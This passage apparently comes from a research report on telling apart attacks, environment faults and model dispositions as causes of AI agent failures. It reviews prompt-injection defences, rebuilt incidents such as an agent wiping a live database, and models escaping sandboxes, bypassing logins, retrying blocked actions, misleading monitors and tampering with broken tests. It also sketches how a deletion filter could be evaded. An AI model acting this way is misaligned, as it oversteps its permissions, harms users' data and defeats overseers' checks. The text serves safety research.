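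Other tests had similar results. In *CapLite* (2026), 20 of 13,935 attacks got past CaMeL, which used 3.3 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose attacks adapt to the defence, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary performance the most on four of five models.

Some of the loss comes from planning before the model has seen any tool output, because a program written that early needs to know the output's format in advance. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), developers can solve this by adding the formats to the tool descriptions once. Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads are harder. On the open-ended tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), a defence that plans in advance but can revise its plan kept more of its usefulness than CaMeL but still lost a lot. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM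 Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found only 7 that took such tasks into account.

How much CaMeL reduces task completion also depends on how often attacks occur. Under attack, Gemini completed 42.7% of its tasks without a defence and 42.5% with CaMeL, since injections also distract an undefended agent from its work. With Llama, CaMeL still lowered completion under attack by about 8 points. A company whose Gemini agent faces constant injection would therefore lose very few completed tasks by using CaMeL, while a company whose agent's failures mostly happen without an attacker would lose a third of its completed tasks to stop attacks it rarely faces.

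### Training a model to resist injection

CaMeL protects a model from prompt injection but leaves the model itself just as susceptible to it. Agent A would leak again if someone moved it to a harness without CaMeL. Developers can reduce the susceptibility itself by training the model on examples of injection.

He and colleagues tested three such methods. StruQ and SecAlign stopped all the fixed attacks on a small Llama model, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 35% to 18% with StruQ and 24% with SecAlign. Meta SecAlign, applied to Llama 3.3 70B, cut the attack success rate from around 20% to 0.8%. It also raised the share of completed tasks from 60% to 78%, largely because the training taught the model to write tool calls without syntax errors. However, an attacker who could adapt still succeeded on 25% of tasks.

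Training therefore works well against common attacks but doesn't replace limits on what the agent can do. It can also have side effects. When testers planted false content in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, for example, the model mistook it for an injection and made up other results.

### Failures with nothing to filter

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the same agents on failures with and without an attacker. They collected 253 reports of agent incidents and used AI agents to rebuild 96 of the incidents as 108 offline tests. Nearly every test has a control version designed to remove only the reported cause.

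In one of these incidents, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. In the rebuilt version, running the project's ordinary software tests wipes the live records, while in the control those tests use a temporary database. Agents wiped the records in about half of the runs of the rebuilt version and in none of the 15 control runs.

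Across all 108 tests, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. The table gives the rates for three kinds of incident.

| Model | No attacker | Injected instructions | Malicious or altered tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
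| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

A defence that detects injected instructions cannot help when there is no attacker. It would not have prevented any of Sonnet 4.6's failures in the first column, and Sonnet 4.6 already resisted the injections without help. The two rates are nearly equal for DeepSeek's model, so it needs protection against both injections and failures that occur without an attacker.

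The last column shows that attackers still matter. In these cases, the user asks the agent to install a tool, and the agent follows the tool author's instructions. In one case, a tool changed after the user had approved it. The agent caused harm in 15 of 16 runs when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 runs when it was tied to a hash of the tool's description that the harness checked at every call.

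These rates depend on which incidents the researchers chose to rebuild, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is. The public reports give some indication, though they may miss attacks that nobody noticed. Of the 72 reported incidents that harmed someone outside a test or demonstration, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were injections, which suggests that a company defending only against injection would leave most of the reported harm unaddressed.

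Wang and colleagues also tested defences taken from the reports and from vendors' fixes, and wrote variants designed to get around some of them. The table shows the total results for all five models.

| Defence | Runs with harm | Runs with harm in adapted variants |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tool calls, such as lists of allowed actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
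| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Confirmation by the user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The comparison is rough because the defences ran on different incidents. Confirmation looks best and can work whatever the cause, but the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for, and a busy person might approve everything. Agents also completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

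### Clearer instructions and a way to stop

An agent that misses a hazard may only need better information. To find out what kind helps, Wang and colleagues took the tests that each model had failed most often and added one thing at a time. Without additions, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of runs. Restating the relevant rule in the user's message lowered the rate to between 67% and 80%. Adding a note after every tool output to name the hazard, for example that the software tests use the live database, lowered it to between 58% and 82%.

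The most effective note also gave the consequence, that running the tests would delete the live data. With this note, Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs, although the rate for the other models was still as high as 62%. Regression to the mean can't explain the improvement, even though the researchers chose the tests with the worst results, because a neutral note of the same length left the rate at 83% to 98%.

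The attachment reader's output could warn the email assistant that the conversion service is outside the company and that using it would disclose the report. A developer can only write such a warning after discovering the hazard, which is one reason to rebuild incidents. The assistant also needs an acceptable alternative, such as asking the employee or returning a partial summary, and it needs to know about it early, because Anthropic's research model was much less likely to quit once it had started looking for another route.

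Better information doesn't help every agent. Wang and colleagues went back to the first harmful step in 208 runs, edited the context in various ways, and had the same model choose again. In 118 runs, at least one edit cut the rate of harm by half or more. In another 42, the model kept choosing the harmful step even with a warning in the latest tool output. Of those 42 runs, 37 used Gemini or DeepSeek models. A developer whose agent persists despite such a warning should stop rewording it and treat the failure as dispositional.

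### Repairing the environment

If a fault in the environment makes harm possible, fixing that fault is often the fastest remedy. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Reuters. Testing resumed under new rules that, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, require hardened test environments without internet access.

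A written rule is a poor substitute for isolation. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the start of the Hugging Face incident with 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers. Half of them couldn't finish their task because their decryption key had supposedly gone to another agent. A configuration file mentioned a shared message board, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key used it to ask for help. When the file listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted. A rule against messaging other workers failed in another version, where 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That version also included a sentence about scoring, so the higher rate doesn't show that the rule backfired.

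Faults in training environments also need repair, because a model may learn from them. Anthropic found that some of Mythos 5's training tasks on simulated websites had no working solution. The model sometimes responded by inventing data, guessing passwords or bypassing logins, and argued that this was acceptable because the sites weren't real. This happened in about 0.025% of its training episodes and became less frequent during training, so these tasks may not have caused the model's later behaviour. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of them, which can help future models but doesn't change models already trained on them.

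### Changing the model or limiting its use

Training can reduce a harmful disposition. In an Anthropic experiment, training a copy of Mythos 5 on more exercises that reward accepting failure nearly halved its average score for biased reasoning.

Anthropic had left such exercises out of the released Mythos 5 partly because it feared they made the model lazy, a concern it now considers largely unfounded. It also penalized the released version during training for asking unnecessary questions. Users may welcome fewer interruptions, but such a penalty could discourage an agent from asking when its instructions are ambiguous. The exercises need to reward stopping only when there is a legitimate obstacle, because in 18.6% of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, the model had made up an excuse to give up.

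While retraining is under way, a developer can restrict the current model's actions. The approval check for destructive commands in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* could be a simple filter that searches each command for patterns associated with deletion. This is enough for a confused agent, which will try something else when a person refuses approval. But an agent that intends to escape monitoring could avoid the filter's patterns by emptying the file that contains the monitoring code instead of deleting it, or by writing a program that deletes it later.

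Anthropic's replays suggest real models differ in this way. Anthropic tested the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, Claude Code. The classifier would have denied 55% of Opus 4.7's actions and 66% of Mythos 5's. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again. Mythos 5 made only simple changes, so Anthropic expects the classifier would mostly have stopped it too, although Anthropic ran few of these replays. Before relying on a filter, a developer can run the same kind of test by blocking the action and seeing what the agent does next.

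### When nobody in a team is responsible

A team of agents can fail at a task that the same model handles safely alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They told the models that the program must catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. They compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers.

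The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The share was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 points lower with two less capable models. The agents on a team mostly kept to their own parts of the program, and teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients or try to fix the problem.

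Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points. This doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, since runs with more testing could differ in other ways, but an experiment supports that explanation. Giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, raised the team's score by 26 points. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements.

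Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work. The safety document raised scores by 15 points when used alone, but hardly affected testing, so it probably worked by making the agents more cautious.

The best arrangement may depend on the task and the model. When the teams built a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and assigning a safety lead with a document only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Still, a developer who saw only the team's sepsis program might have retrained a model that already made safer choices when working alone.

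### The cost of blaming the wrong cause

If a company wrongly attributes a failure to the environment, the agent's tendency will reappear elsewhere. For example, even with a filter that blocked every prompt injection, Agent B would keep leaking, including from mailboxes that no stranger has ever written to.

Something similar could have happened with Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic attributed the intrusion mainly to a configuration error. Correcting it would have prevented the intrusion in that exercise but not the UK AISI incident, in which the testers had deliberately provided internet access. The tendency also appeared outside cybersecurity, when Anthropic simulated ordinary programming jobs that an agent couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its restricted environment. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

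If a company wrongly blames the agent, it may pay for retraining that doesn't help. For example, if a forged policy in the agent's memory caused the failure, it may still be there after retraining. Retraining can also make the agent worse if the tasks are defective. Suppose an agent trains on 100 programming tasks, 10 of which have a broken test that rejects every correct solution. An honest agent that solves all the tasks earns 90 points. An agent that does the same work but also tampers with the broken tests earns 100. The extra 10 points come only from tampering, so the training encourages it.

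Hu and colleagues argue that treating task defects as agent errors corrupts what the agent learns. The company could remove the ten tasks or reward the agent for reporting the fault. But if it relies on a judge that too often attributes failures to the tasks, it will also discard real mistakes that the agent should learn from.

### Do layered defences make attribution unnecessary?

A company could install several defences at once instead of first identifying the cause, so that one stops what another misses. Anthropic takes a layered approach because it expects any single layer to fail sometimes. This is reasonable because attribution is slow and can be wrong, as Anthropic's first explanation was. Some protections also work whatever the cause. For example, Anthropic now has monitors that halt a training or evaluation run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Such protections are worth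 installing before an investigation is complete.

But few companies could afford every layer, and spending on the wrong one leaves less money for the right one. With CaMeL, some companies' agents would also complete a third fewer tasks, and asking the user to confirm actions can prevent useful work too.

Layers may also fail together. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but could both miss the full 10% if the same misleading argument fools them. Mythos 5's claims that its target was simulated misled the monitor that read its reasoning, so a second monitor reading the same text might have added little. Knowing this gave Anthropic a reason to use a monitor that is given only the actions and their results.

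Blocking an action doesn't remove its cause either. In their survey of agents that update themselves, Chen and colleagues note that measuring whether an action was immediately blocked doesn't show whether its cause was repaired. A poisoned memory, for example, may keep prompting the same action until one attempt gets through.

The cause also affects how urgently to respond and whether to keep the model in use. A configuration error may need only a short pause to fix one test environment, but a harmful disposition stays with the model wherever it is used. After its own incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model involved and held its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter whether it will hold comparable training runs or deployments until METR finishes its review. *If we had a misalignment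 warning shot* suggests intermediate options, such as monitoring the model more strictly even if that makes it less useful, or giving the safety team more staff and computing power.

After a repair, the company can rerun the incident to see whether the repair worked. If it fixed the environment, a run without harm in the fixed environment shows only that the fix works. To find out whether a new model is safer, the company has to leave the original hazard in place. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 this way on 63 of their rebuilt incidents. The model caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same incidents. Auditing a model this way costs between $0.54 and $47, which is low enough to repeat for every release.
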